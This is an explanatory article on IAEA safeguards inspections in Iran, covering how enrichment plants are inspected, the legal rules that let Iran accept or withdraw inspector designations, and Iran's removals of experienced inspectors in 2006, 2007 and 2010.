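# Iran's withdrawal of inspector designations and pressure on IAEA inspectors

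## What IAEA inspectors do in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that checks whether states keep their declared nuclear material out of weapons. Its inspectors work in Iran under a treaty that took effect on 15 May 1974. Under that treaty, Iran approves each inspector by name and may later withdraw its approval, as it did in September 2023 for several of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Iran has also put pressure on inspectors in other ways, and since June 2025 it has kept them out of most of its nuclear sites. How much these actions hinder the IAEA depends on what inspectors do inside a plant, which is hard to understand without some idea of what the plant is for.

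### Enrichment at Natanz and Fordow

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only 0.71% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, and enrichment raises that share. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 1990), a training manual for new IAEA inspectors, gives a range of 2 to 5% for ordinary power reactors and 20% to above 90% for research reactors. Uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as low-enriched, and uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

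The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by some other small difference, and a centrifuge plant uses their mass. Operators convert the uranium to a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), and feed it into a hollow cylinder spinning at high speed in a vacuum. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Two streams leave the machine, one enriched and one depleted. The improvement has a standard measure, the separation factor:

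α = [x / (1 − x)] ÷ [y / (1 − y)]

Here x is the share of uranium-235 in the enriched stream and y is its share in the depleted stream. A single centrifuge handles very little gas, so operators connect many in parallel to form a stage. They then connect the stages in series to form a cascade, sending enriched gas forward and depleted gas back. Whitaker estimates that enriching natural uranium to 3% takes about ten stages if α is 1.5 and hundreds if α is 1.004.

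A cascade that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator feeds the product through again or pipes one cascade into the next. Most of the enrichment work is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. Leaving losses aside, a kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 141 kg of natural uranium, 20 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, 1.7 kg at 60% or 1.1 kg at 90%.

Iran had three enrichment plants known to be operating before June 2025: a large one and a pilot plant at Natanz, and a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), a report to the Agency's governing board, lists 66 cascades running at the large plant in late October 2024, all of them enriching uranium to up to 5%. The pilot plant and Fordow enriched material at that level further, some of it to 60%. Together they produced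 26 kg of UF6 at up to 60% in ten weeks. Fordow's share came from only 335 centrifuges in two interconnected cascades, which helps explain why inspectors care so much about how the pipes run. No other state without nuclear weapons was producing highly enriched uranium.

### What safeguards are for

The IAEA uses the term "safeguards" for its accounting, inspections, cameras, seals and samples. Iran's safeguards agreement is a treaty that follows the IAEA's published model text, INFCIRC/153. The model defines the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The objective does not include prevention, and an inspector who finds something wrong can only report it to Vienna.

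A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for a first bomb, allowing for waste. For highly enriched uranium, the Agency sets it at 25 kg of contained uranium-235. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) cites Agency figures that put Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to up to 60% at 440.9 kg. That stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The head of the Agency has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

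The basic tool is bookkeeping. For each defined area of a plant the Agency works out the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

It does this once for all uranium and once for uranium-235. The answer is never exactly zero, because scales and instruments have errors and some uranium sticks inside the pipes. The Agency has to decide whether measurement error can explain the gap.

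This kind of balance covers only declared material. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a December 2019 guide for people who build such plants, describes two kinds of misuse besides theft from the declared flow. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to the normal level and remove it, or run the plant to a higher enrichment than declared. In the first case the declared books might still balance, so someone would have to examine the plant itself to detect the misuse.

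Agency guidelines call for a monthly check on highly enriched material. Henry Sokolski, a long-standing critic of the system, thinks this is far too slow. He points out in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds* that the Agency itself estimates it takes seven to ten days to turn highly enriched metal into bomb components. His point is weaker for Iran than for a state with a store of metal, since in late 2024 Iran held nearly all its 60% uranium as UF6, which it would first have to convert to metal. Even so, missing one or two visits uses up most of the warning time.

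### A visit to an enrichment plant

The 2019 guide describes commercial centrifuge plants. Arrangements in Iran have differed in detail, but inspectors do much the same work there. The Agency verifies the whole inventory once a year, usually makes interim inspections every month, and may add unannounced ones at random. For a routine inspection, it normally gives the state at least 24 hours' notice at the more sensitive facilities and a week at others. State officials may accompany the inspector throughout, provided they do not cause delay.

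The inspector starts with the operator's list of every UF6 cylinder on site, which records each cylinder's empty weight, full weight, enrichment and movements. The inspector compares this list with the source documents and with what the state has reported to the IAEA. At some plants, the operator enters each change in an electronic "mailbox", typically within a day, and nobody can later retract the entry. The operator then keeps the cylinder in a set place for a set time in case the IAEA selects it for inspection.

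The inspector next selects some cylinders at random and has them weighed, generally on the operator's scale, since it is the most accurate one available. To guard against a doctored scale, the inspector first tests it with certified weights that the Agency can keep at the plant under seal. A portable radiation detector held against the cylinder gives a quick reading of the enrichment. For a smaller number of cylinders, the inspector takes a sample of the material for the Agency's laboratories, which is slow and intrusive but much more precise. A quick measurement will detect an empty cylinder substituted for a full one, but only precise analysis will detect an operator who repeatedly diverts very small amounts from the flow. WMRA (2015), a public radio station reporting on inspectors' preparation for work in Iran, described a measurement of 606 grams of plutonium in a can that was accurate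 to within a gram.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened what it closes, so an inspector who finds one intact on a cylinder can concentrate on the cylinders without one. The cameras take pictures at intervals. Some store them on a memory card and others send them straight to headquarters, according to the IAEA's *Faces of Safeguards* (2017). The Agency calls the resulting unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Maintaining it still requires inspectors to visit. Sokolski cites an internal audit of May 2005 that counted 12 camera blackouts of more than 30 hours over six years, all of which the Agency discovered only when inspectors came to collect the recordings. Remote transmission has improved since then, but cameras still record only what is in their field of view.

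Then the inspector enters the cascade hall, the most sensitive part of the plant for both sides. The operator has trade secrets there and may confine the visit to an agreed route or, where that is not enough, cover equipment. The inspector carries the declared design and checks the hall against it, looking for extra valves, points where someone could feed in or draw off gas, pipes that leave the hall but appear in no drawing, and cascades that the operator has connected in a new way. At some plants the inspector also measures the enrichment of the gas through the wall of a header pipe, which collects gas from a cascade. The inspector has to trace that pipe by eye all the way back to the cascade for the reading to be meaningful.

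Finally, inspectors take swipe samples by wiping a cloth over a surface and sealing it for analysis. Enrichment plants shed tiny particles of uranium, and a mass spectrometer can measure the enrichment of individual particles, so dust on a valve may reveal a production run that ended long before the visit. The Agency has used the method since 1996 to look for enrichment above declared levels. Its analysts do not know where a sample comes from.

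Much of an inspector's work is routine measurement. Procedures specify how to weigh a cylinder, read a detector or examine a seal, the cylinders are chosen at random, and two competent inspectors should get the same result. Inspecting the cascade hall takes more judgement. Inspectors must decide whether an unfamiliar pipe has a harmless purpose, which surfaces to swipe, whether a discrepancy in the books is a mistake or a warning sign, and whether the operator's explanation fits how the plant looked months earlier. Instruments cannot settle these questions, and someone who has walked the same hall many times starts with an advantage that a replacement cannot simply get from a manual. Routine measurement also takes some skill, for example in drawing a representative sample. In an IAEA article on the job, Hilario Munyaradzi, a former field inspector who trains recruits, names "adaptability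 and good judgement" among its requirements. New inspectors get five or six months of training, usually make their first visits under a more experienced colleague and have a mentor for a year.

### Three layers of access

What an inspector may see in Iran has depended on three agreements, each adding to the one beneath it.

The 1974 safeguards agreement is the foundation for IAEA inspections in Iran. It covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, provides for regular inspections at declared plants, and sets the rule for approving inspectors. Under the model text, it lasts as long as the state belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. By design, it does not apply safeguards to uranium in mining or ore processing, or to centrifuges that have never held uranium, since these are not nuclear material.

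Iran also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, which supplements its safeguards agreement. The protocol required Iran to provide broader declarations and allowed the Agency "complementary access", meaning visits to other places on nuclear sites and to locations elsewhere in the country. It was the main help in determining whether a state has undeclared nuclear activities, which bookkeeping cannot show.

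The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, added to the earlier inspection arrangements. Iran reached it with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, and the European Union also took part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal let the Agency monitor things that the 1974 agreement leaves out, such as uranium ore concentrate and the manufacture of centrifuge rotors, and gave it daily access on request to Natanz and Fordow.

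Iran began to cut back its commitments under the deal on 8 May 2019, a year after the United States announced its withdrawal. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying them, along with the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it decided to remove the cameras and monitors that the Agency had installed under the deal. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Iran not to abandon nuclear technology on a "bullying" power's demand* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war to 18 June, after which talks on a final agreement stalled.

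By November 2024 the IAEA had concluded that it could never reconstruct how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made since the Agency lost the two layers of monitoring above the 1974 safeguards agreement. Inspectors were still entering the enrichment halls under that agreement. Between 29 October and 6 November 2024 they checked all three enrichment plants and could report which cascades were running and on what feed. But with the other two layers gone, the Agency had little else to rely on when Iran rejected a particular inspector.

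### The people and bodies involved

Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General since December 2019, proposes inspectors to states and reports on Iran to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can call on a state to take urgent action, but it cannot itself force a state to admit inspectors. It can refer a case to the UN Security Council if the Agency is unable to verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

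The main body on the Iranian side is the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the enrichment programme. Its head, Mohammad Eslami, has been among the Agency's sharpest critics. In PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), a late-November report by Iranian state media, he ruled out inspections under threat of attack while the Agency declines to condemn the strikes.

In 2023 Iran kept its plants open and let inspections continue, but changed who could carry them out. This was less conspicuous than closing a site, which lets the Board see at once what it has lost. It raises the question of how far a state can weaken monitoring by restricting inspectors rather than access to sites.

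## The rule that lets a state accept and reject its inspectors

Iran's power to remove an inspector comes from two articles of its 1974 safeguards agreement. Article 9 makes every inspector subject to Iran's consent, and Article 85 sets out the procedure. They closely follow paragraphs 9 and 85 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model text, so other states with agreements on that model have the same power. A state may refuse someone who has never inspected there or drop someone it accepted years earlier. Dropping an accepted inspector is more useful to a government that wants to weaken monitoring, because by then it has seen how the person works.

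### From proposal to withdrawal

The IAEA's Board first approves a staff member as an inspector in general, and designation then assigns that person to a particular country. To begin designation, Article 85 of the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) requires the Director General to send the government the official's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant particulars. The government has 30 days from receipt to reply whether it accepts. If it does, the Director General may designate the official as an inspector for Iran and must tell the government so. The official can work there once he or she has a visa.

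A state can end an inspector's designation at any point by objecting to it. Paragraph 9 of the model agreement, reproduced in *IAEA Safeguards* (2026), the NPT Briefing Book's collection of the main legal texts, obliges the Agency to "secure the consent of the State" to each designation. The state may object when it receives the proposal or "at any other time after a designation has been made", and the Agency must then propose someone else. If the inspector is already working in the country, Article 85 requires the Director General to inform the government "immediately" that the designation has ended. The wording does not appear to let him keep the inspector in place while he contests the objection.

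The 30-day limit is weak because the Director General may designate only an official whom the government has accepted. A government that never answers has in effect refused. It may have broken its duty to reply, but the agreement attaches no consequence to that. The government can also reject any replacement the Director General proposes, and each new proposal requires another letter and another 30-day period.

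When a safeguards agreement first takes effect, the Agency needs inspectors quickly to examine plant designs and check the opening stock of nuclear material. Article 85 therefore asks both sides to complete their designations within 30 days if possible, and allows temporary designations if not. It has no similar arrangement for gaps that arise later because the state has removed inspectors.

### Where the veto came from

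The IAEA's founding Statute, adopted in 1956, requires the Agency to consult a state before designating inspectors, but not to obtain its agreement. The Board introduced consent in 1960, in rules it drew up as a guide for negotiating safeguards agreements. The IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960) already contains nearly all of the present procedure: the letter giving the candidate's nationality and grade, the 30-day period, the right to object at any time and the duty to propose an alternative.

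At that stage the Board had not settled who the inspectors would be. One proposal was to use only regular Agency officials. Another was to recruit from a broad range of member states, including both suppliers and recipients of nuclear material. Under that plan, the country under inspection and any country that had supplied it could each have asked to add an inspector of its choice. The Board put the question off for a year. In June 1961 it decided that the Director General would appoint staff officials as inspectors after the Board had approved them.

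The IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961, GC(V)/INF/39) records that decision and reprints the rules. Later agreements call its annex the Inspectors Document. The inspected state got no seat on the inspection team, but it kept its veto and the right to send its own officials with the inspectors. The Director General stressed in the covering memorandum that the rules would bind a state only through an agreement that incorporated them.

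Safeguards agreements incorporated the provisions of the Inspectors Document. INFCIRC/66, the safeguards system that the Agency used before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, defines an "inspector" as an official designated in accordance with that document. After the treaty took effect in 1970, member states negotiated a new model agreement, INFCIRC/153, and wrote the veto into it rather than returning to consultation.

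Under the IAEA's 1961 rules, the Director General could refer a state's repeated refusals of inspectors to the Board if "in his opinion" they would impede inspections. The later model omits those three words, but it places a general duty on the state to take the steps inspectors need to do their work effectively. In Iran's agreement, this duty is in Article 9(b), directly below the state's veto in Article 9(a).

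### Why states wanted it

States had reasons for the veto that had little to do with hiding a weapons programme. Inspectors are foreigners who enter some of a country's most sensitive buildings, and agreements give them legal immunity for their official acts. A government that suspects one of spying cannot simply prosecute, so it wants a way to send the person home. Governments have the same remedy against foreign diplomats, whom they may declare *persona non grata* at any time without explaining why. However, they hesitate to expel diplomats because the other side can expel theirs, whereas the Agency has nobody to expel in return.

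Commercial secrecy was another concern. Around 1970, West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, worried that inspectors would learn things of value to competitors. To protect against this, INFCIRC/153 allows the Agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs and forbids it to pass on what it learns. A state can also insist that the Agency study especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises. These rules rely on inspectors keeping their word. A state that doubts they will can use the veto to keep out a particular person, or everyone from a rival country, since it learns each candidate's nationality at the start.

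Sovereignty also helps explain the rule. The Statute requires the Agency to respect the sovereign rights of states, and the governments that wrote the inspection rules expected them to apply to many of their own plants. They were unlikely to give an international body the final say over which foreigners could enter.

These reasons all concern the individual inspector. They are a good case for removing one person whom a government distrusts but a much weaker one for removing a whole group of experienced inspectors without explanation, though the procedure is the same for both.

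### The limit on "repeated refusal"

Article 9 contains one check on the veto. If Iran's "repeated refusal" to accept designations would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board, which considers it "with a view to its taking appropriate action". The provision defines almost none of its important terms.

The meaning of "refusal" is also uncertain. Iran may "object" to an inspector before or after designation, but the limit applies to a refusal "to accept the designation". The more plausible reading is that this covers both kinds of objection. The 1961 rules treat them as one kind of act and place the limit right after them, and it would be odd to have a check on rejecting new inspectors but none on removing working ones. A government could still argue for a narrower reading, in which withdrawing acceptance of a working inspector is not a refusal to accept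 one, and a state could remove any number of inspectors without reaching the limit.

"Repeated" has no defined number or time period. A single letter removing several inspectors might count as one refusal or several. Refusals of different people by different governments, ten years apart, might or might not count as repeated.

It is also unclear who decides that inspections "would be impeded". The 1961 rules clearly left this to the Director General, while the 1974 agreement does not assign the decision to anyone. In practice the process must still begin with the Director General, because under Article 9 the Board takes up the matter on his referral. But he can no longer rely on his opinion alone, and the state can dispute whether the condition has been met.

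The Director General has to describe each candidate in some detail, but the government can reject them without giving a reason. This makes the limit hard to apply, since a state that fears an inspector is a spy can send the same letter as one that wants a less capable team. The Board would have to infer the state's motive from the pattern of inspectors it had removed.

A replacement also does not have to be as skilled as the inspector removed. The Agency must propose "an alternative designation or designations". The Director General can choose an equally experienced candidate if he has one, but Iran can refuse that candidate and accept a beginner.

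A loss of skill is particularly hard to present as an impediment because the agreement measures inspection in days. Its unit is the man-day, a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. For a plant with uranium enriched to more than 5%, the ceiling on routine inspection is

30 × √E man-days a year

but never lower than 450. Here E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this means the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant holding all of the 440.9 kg of 60% uranium that Iran had in 2025 and nothing else would have an E of 440.9 × 0.6², or about 159. The formula then gives 378 man-days, so the higher figure of 450 would apply. A newcomer's day counts towards this total exactly as much as a day's work by someone who has known the plant for ten years. A state could remove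 the best inspectors, admit others for all 450 days and truthfully say that it had not stopped a single inspection.

The best legal reply to this is Article 9(b), which requires Iran to take the steps needed for inspectors to "effectively discharge their functions". If effectiveness depends on experience, removing a team's experienced members could breach this duty even though each separate objection was allowed. States must also perform treaties in good faith, which is hard to reconcile with using a right granted by a treaty to defeat that treaty's purpose. However, Article 9(a) grants the right to object specifically and without conditions, and lawyers usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one in the same text. Article 9 also refers repeated refusals to the Board without calling them a violation, which suggests that the drafters saw them as a political problem to be resolved.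 The argument from Article 9(b) is therefore reasonable for a large or targeted removal but weak for an isolated one.

### What the Board can do with a referral

"Appropriate action" is as vague as the rest of the provision, but two other articles give the Board more definite powers. Article 18 lets it call on Iran to take a step that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even before any legal dispute is settled. In principle the Board could use this to demand that Iran take an inspector back, though it would have to show why that inspector was essential.

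Article 19 is more serious because it lets the Board report Iran to the UN Security Council if it finds that verification has failed. The Board must first give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure it and consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide. These requirements favour a state that restricts inspectors but keeps its plants open. Other inspectors are still weighing cylinders and collecting samples, so the Agency can verify a good deal, and the Board would find it difficult to conclude that verification has failed.

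Iran and the Agency can also take a dispute over the meaning of the agreement to arbitration, but not a finding under Article 19. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chair. If either side stalls for 30 days, the other may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. The tribunal's decision binds both sides and could settle whether Article 9(b) restricts the veto, but the removed inspectors would be away from the plants while the tribunal deliberated.

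The rules for limiting access to places are stricter than those for limiting inspectors. If Iran decides that unusual circumstances require extended limits on the Agency's access, the two sides must promptly make arrangements that allow the Agency to keep doing its job, and the Director General must report each arrangement to the Board. For limits on inspectors, the only special procedure is the referral for repeated refusal.

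### Acceptance by silence under the Additional Protocol

The Agency began a general review of safeguards after 1991, when it emerged that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. The review mostly concerned access and information, but it also covered how inspectors are designated. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace the idea of changing designation to a paper that the Director General gave the Board in February 1993. Borrowing from the new Chemical Weapons Convention, he suggested that states accept every inspector the Board had approved, with the option of objecting later, and grant them multiple-entry visas automatically. Some states supported the paper's proposals, but the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, generally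 opposed them, and the Board took no decision.

The idea returned in the Agency staff's draft protocol of 1996, under which an inspector would count as designated unless the state rejected the person within two months. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) reproduce the draft in the second volume of that history, along with a table in which the staff sorted their proposals by legal basis. The staff concluded that simpler designation needed new legal authority. They grouped it with satellite communications and joint work with national authorities as measures for making better use of the existing system, which suggests that they saw it mainly as a way to reduce paperwork.

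A committee of the Board worked on the text from July 1996 to April 1997, with 61 states attending each of its first three sessions. During that work, the period for rejecting an inspector grew from two months to three. The Board approved the result on 15 May 1997, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). Under Article 11 of the final protocol, the Director General notifies the state whenever the Board approves an official as an inspector. The state then has three months to reject the official, starting seven days after he sends the notice by registered mail. If it does not, the official is automatically designated.

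Under the 1974 agreement, a slow or uncooperative ministry can block an inspector by leaving a letter unanswered. The protocol treats silence as acceptance, so the ministry has to reject an inspector openly to block them. The protocol also covers every inspector the Board approves, so the Agency can build a large pool of designated inspectors without waiting for a reply on each name.

Under the protocol, a state can remove an inspector as easily as before. Article 11 repeats the provision for the Director General to withdraw a designation at the state's request. The state need not give reasons, and there is no limit on how many inspectors it can remove. The 1993 proposal and the 1996 draft also kept the state's right to object later. Where the protocol has no rule, the safeguards agreement still applies, so the duty to propose an alternative and the vague limit on repeated refusal remain.

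### The 2015 deal and the position in 2023

In section N of the first annex to the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to increase the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months of the start of implementation. It would "generally allow" inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, consistent with its own laws. That excluded Americans, since the United States broke off relations with Iran in 1980, and the word "generally" allowed for other exceptions. Iran also agreed to issue long-term visas and provide working space for inspectors at its nuclear sites.

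These terms helped the Agency keep people in Iran continuously but did not protect any particular inspector. Any mix of experienced and new inspectors could meet the target of 130 to 150, and Iran could remove several people from a list of that length and still meet the target.

| | 1974 safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol | 2015 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Iran does not reply to a proposal | No designation | Designation after three months | No separate rule |
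| Removal of an accepted inspector | At any time, without reasons | At Iran's request, without reasons | No separate rule |
| Number of inspectors | No figure | No figure | 130 to 150 |
| Visas | "As quickly as possible" | Within one month, for multiple entries, valid for at least a year | Long-term |
| Position in September 2023 | In force | Signed, never in force, no longer applied | No longer applied |

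By September 2023 only the oldest of these arrangements was operating, because Iran had stopped applying the other two in February 2021 (IAEA, 2024). Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003, but the NPT Briefing Book's list of protocols shows no date of entry into force for it as of the end of 2025. Iran had applied the protocol provisionally, which a state may do before it completes its legal procedures for joining. Provisional application is easier to end than a treaty in force. Iran could not drop the safeguards agreement in the same way without leaving the non-proliferation treaty.

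Western governments have often urged Iran to return to the protocol. Doing so would make it much easier to detect undeclared sites, but the protocol would have made less difference to the removal of inspectors. Iran could have sent the same request in September 2023 with the protocol fully in force, and the Director General would have had to act on it. However, the protocol treats a state's silence as acceptance of a proposed inspector, so replacements could already have been on the list, whereas under Article 85 the Agency needed Iran's approval for each new inspector.

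### Visas as a second veto

An accepted inspector still needs a visa to enter the country. Article 86 of the 1974 agreement requires Iran to grant or renew "appropriate visas" for designated inspectors "as quickly as possible", and the IAEA's 1961 rules were almost the same. There is no deadline, no minimum period of validity and no requirement that a visa allow more than one entry. A government can therefore accept an inspector but delay the visa, or issue a visa for a single visit and decide again before each later one.

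Single-entry visas also undermine the unannounced inspections that Article 84 allows, because an inspector based in Vienna must apply for a new visa before each trip, which alerts the state. The Agency's staff therefore argued in 1996 that states already had to provide long-term or multiple-entry visas, or visa-free entry, wherever unannounced inspections required it. The staff's table, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, cites the model's paragraphs on unannounced inspections and visas as authority, and their draft protocol had no separate article on the subject. The argument is sensible, though it reads a lot into the phrase "appropriate visas". The negotiators evidently preferred a firmer rule, and Article 12 of the final protocol requires a state to issue a multiple-entry visa within one month of a request, make it valid for at least a year and renew it for as long as the designation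 lasts.

That obligation ended in 2021 along with the rest of the protocol, so in 2023 the only deadline for visas was "as quickly as possible". A long delay might breach Article 86 or the general duty in Article 9(b), but someone would have to show that it was deliberate and not ordinary bureaucracy. For a government that wants to keep an inspector away, a delayed visa has an advantage over a formal objection. An objection obliges the Agency to look for a replacement and may count towards "repeated refusal". A delayed visa leaves the inspector on the list of people designated for Iran, so the total does not change.

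## Iran's earlier removals of inspectors, 2006 to 2011

Iran had used its veto against experienced inspectors long before September 2023. The three main episodes, in 2006, 2007 and 2010, each arose from a different dispute. Comparing them with the 2023 removal tests whether it was "unprecedented", as Rafael Grossi described it. The earlier episodes also show how the vague limit on "repeated refusal" worked in practice when the Agency had grounds to invoke it.

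### The exclusion of Chris Charlier

In early 2006 Chris Charlier, a Belgian with about 25 years at the IAEA, headed its Iran section. That July he told a German newspaper, *Welt am Sonntag*, that Iran had not let him in since April, and a Western diplomat confirmed it in Reuters' *Iran bans senior UN inspector* (2006). UN officials quoted in Dawn's *Iran asks watchdog to remove official* attributed the ban to Iranian displeasure with his work. The German paper also quoted Charlier as saying that he believed Iran had a clandestine nuclear programme, and suggested a link to weapons. The interview cannot have caused the ban, which began three months earlier, though he may have expressed the same view before then.

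Charlier's position in Vienna was unclear for some months. He said he had had no contact with the Iranian file since April, while a senior diplomat at the IAEA told Reuters that Charlier still headed the section. In August a staff report for the US House intelligence committee alleged that the IAEA had removed him for raising concerns about Iranian deception. The IAEA called this "incorrect and misleading" in a letter summarised in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA brands US Report on Iran 'erroneous' and 'misleading'* (2006).

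In January 2007 Iran wrote to the IAEA asking for his removal. Diplomats cited in News Sniffer's *Iran rejects UN's chief inspector*, an archived copy of a BBC story, said Iran also demanded that he see no reports on the country. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that an unnamed Iranian diplomat accused him of passing on confidential information. The US State Department accused Iran of "inspector shopping", according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Calls Iran's Demands On Nuclear Inspectors 'Outrageous'* (2007).

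Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, moved Charlier to the section for Brazil and Argentina from 1 April 2007 and gave the Iran section to another inspector of similar seniority. A diplomat quoted in The Irish Times' *UN inspector removed from Iran post* dismissed Iran's accusations and denied that ElBaradei wanted to appease Tehran. The diplomat said a section head who could not get a visa could not do the job properly. That is a sensible reason, but the transfer gave Iran a say over who managed its file in Vienna, a right it does not have under the safeguards agreement. There is no sign that the Board took up the case.

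Charlier may not have been the only person Iran rejected individually that year. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010), a September report from the IAEA to its Board, mentions requests dating back to 2006 to withdraw four inspectors with experience in Iran. It does not name them, so Charlier could be one of the four.

Iran also withheld visas from inspectors that summer. On 31 July 2006 the Security Council demanded that it suspend enrichment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) reports that from about then until 29 August, Iran declined to issue one-year, multiple-entry visas to designated inspectors. Iran had agreed to provide these visas under the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules that accompany its safeguards agreement, so the Agency had a firmer basis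 for complaint than the loose wording of Article 86. On 30 August, the day before the Agency's report to the Council was due, Iran issued two of the visas and promised the rest by 10 September "following the normal administration process". The timing suggests that the delay was deliberate. In August Iran also refused inspectors access to the large plant at Natanz, then let them in between the 26th and the 30th.

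### The refusal of 38 inspectors in January 2007

On 23 December 2006 the Security Council adopted resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions on Iran. Iran responded with a letter about inspectors that reached the IAEA on 17 January 2007 and became public five days later. The letter affected 48 people, though news reports gave the number as 38. According to the IAEA's February report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions of Security Council* (2007), Iran objected to 38 inspectors it had already accepted and refused 10 people whom the Agency had proposed as replacements for inspectors who had left its staff.

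Iranian officials and media gave several explanations for the ban on 38 inspectors. The news agency ISNA described it as a "first step" in limiting cooperation, as parliament had demanded after the sanctions (The Irish Times, *Iran bans 38 nuclear inspectors*). A government spokesman called it "a routine and legal decision" (Iran Watch, *After Banning 38 IAEA Inspectors from Entering the Country, Iran Pledges to*, 2007). Three days later, an anonymous Iranian diplomat spoke of inspectors who "carry out unprofessional measures".

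Iran gave its most revealing explanation in a note that the Agency circulated to its members in September 2010 (Spanish edition: IAEA, *Comunicación de fecha 14 de septiembre de 2010 recibida de la Misión*, 2010). Iran wrote that the 38 inspectors came from France, Britain, Germany and the United States, and that these countries had taken it to the Security Council. The note misdates the removal to 2006, and Arms Control Wonk's *Two Can Play at This Game* (2007) lists Canadians instead of Americans. In both accounts, Iran selected the inspectors by nationality. It is very unlikely that all 38 inspectors from four countries had behaved unprofessionally while none of their colleagues from other countries had.

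In a mild reply on 23 January, the Agency expressed regret, asked Iran to reconsider and warned of "diminished operational flexibility and less efficient use of resources". Its public response was milder still, with Fleming (2007) saying in *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* that the Agency still had enough designated inspectors to do its work. The February report supports this, since the Agency could still verify that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material.

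Iran had still sent no new information on the matter when the IAEA's May 2007 report went to the Board. On 12 July, during talks on a plan to settle old questions about its programme, Iran accepted five additional inspectors and agreed to one-year visas for 14 inspectors and other staff. The text of the plan, reproduced by the Acronym Institute (2007), describes the five only as "additional", and they were in any case far fewer than the 48 refused. In July 2010 the Agency was still asking Iran to take the 38 back. ElBaradei had not made a formal referral for repeated refusal, and one would have been hard to justify after his spokesperson had said that inspections could continue as before.

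### The two inspectors barred in June 2010

The 2010 case began with a paragraph in an Agency report of 31 May. During a visit in January, inspectors had learned, presumably from Iranian technicians, that a research laboratory was working on pyroprocessing. This high-temperature method can produce uranium metal, the form needed for a bomb. When inspectors returned in April, the equipment was gone, according to *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report* (Crail, 2010). Iran denied doing such work and denied moving anything.

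On 3 June Iran warned the Agency that if confidential information from inspections leaked "in any way", its "first reaction" would be to withdraw the designation of the "relevant inspector(s)". On 9 June the Security Council imposed further sanctions. The next day Iran objected to two inspectors who had recently worked in the country, citing "false and wrong statements" in the May report. AFP's *Iran bars two UN nuclear inspectors* reports that Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, also accused the two of leaking information.

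Iran's complaint about leaks had some basis in the Agency's duty of confidentiality, which limits what it may share even with the Board. In its September note, Iran argued that the Agency's reports contained far more technical detail than the Board needed, and that current and former officials passed information to the press. But the Director General issued the May report, and many people in Vienna had access to it. Iran published no evidence that these two inspectors had leaked anything.

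The Agency defended its staff more firmly than in 2007. The IAEA's June 2010 statement, *Inspectors in Iran*, expressed "full confidence" in the two inspectors and called the report "fully accurate". Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, later told the Board that both had long experience in Iran. At a meeting on 20 July, the Agency told Iran's ambassador that repeatedly objecting to experienced inspectors "hampers the inspection process". Its complaint was now about the loss of knowledge rather than flexibility and resources, as in 2007. Iran answered that the phrase about experience in Iran's fuel cycle had no technical meaning and insulted the other inspectors.

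Iran accepted five new inspectors that year, in letters of 14 April and 16 August. The first letter came before the dispute, so the five were not simply replacements for the two. The Agency acknowledged the new acceptances but kept asking for its experienced inspectors.

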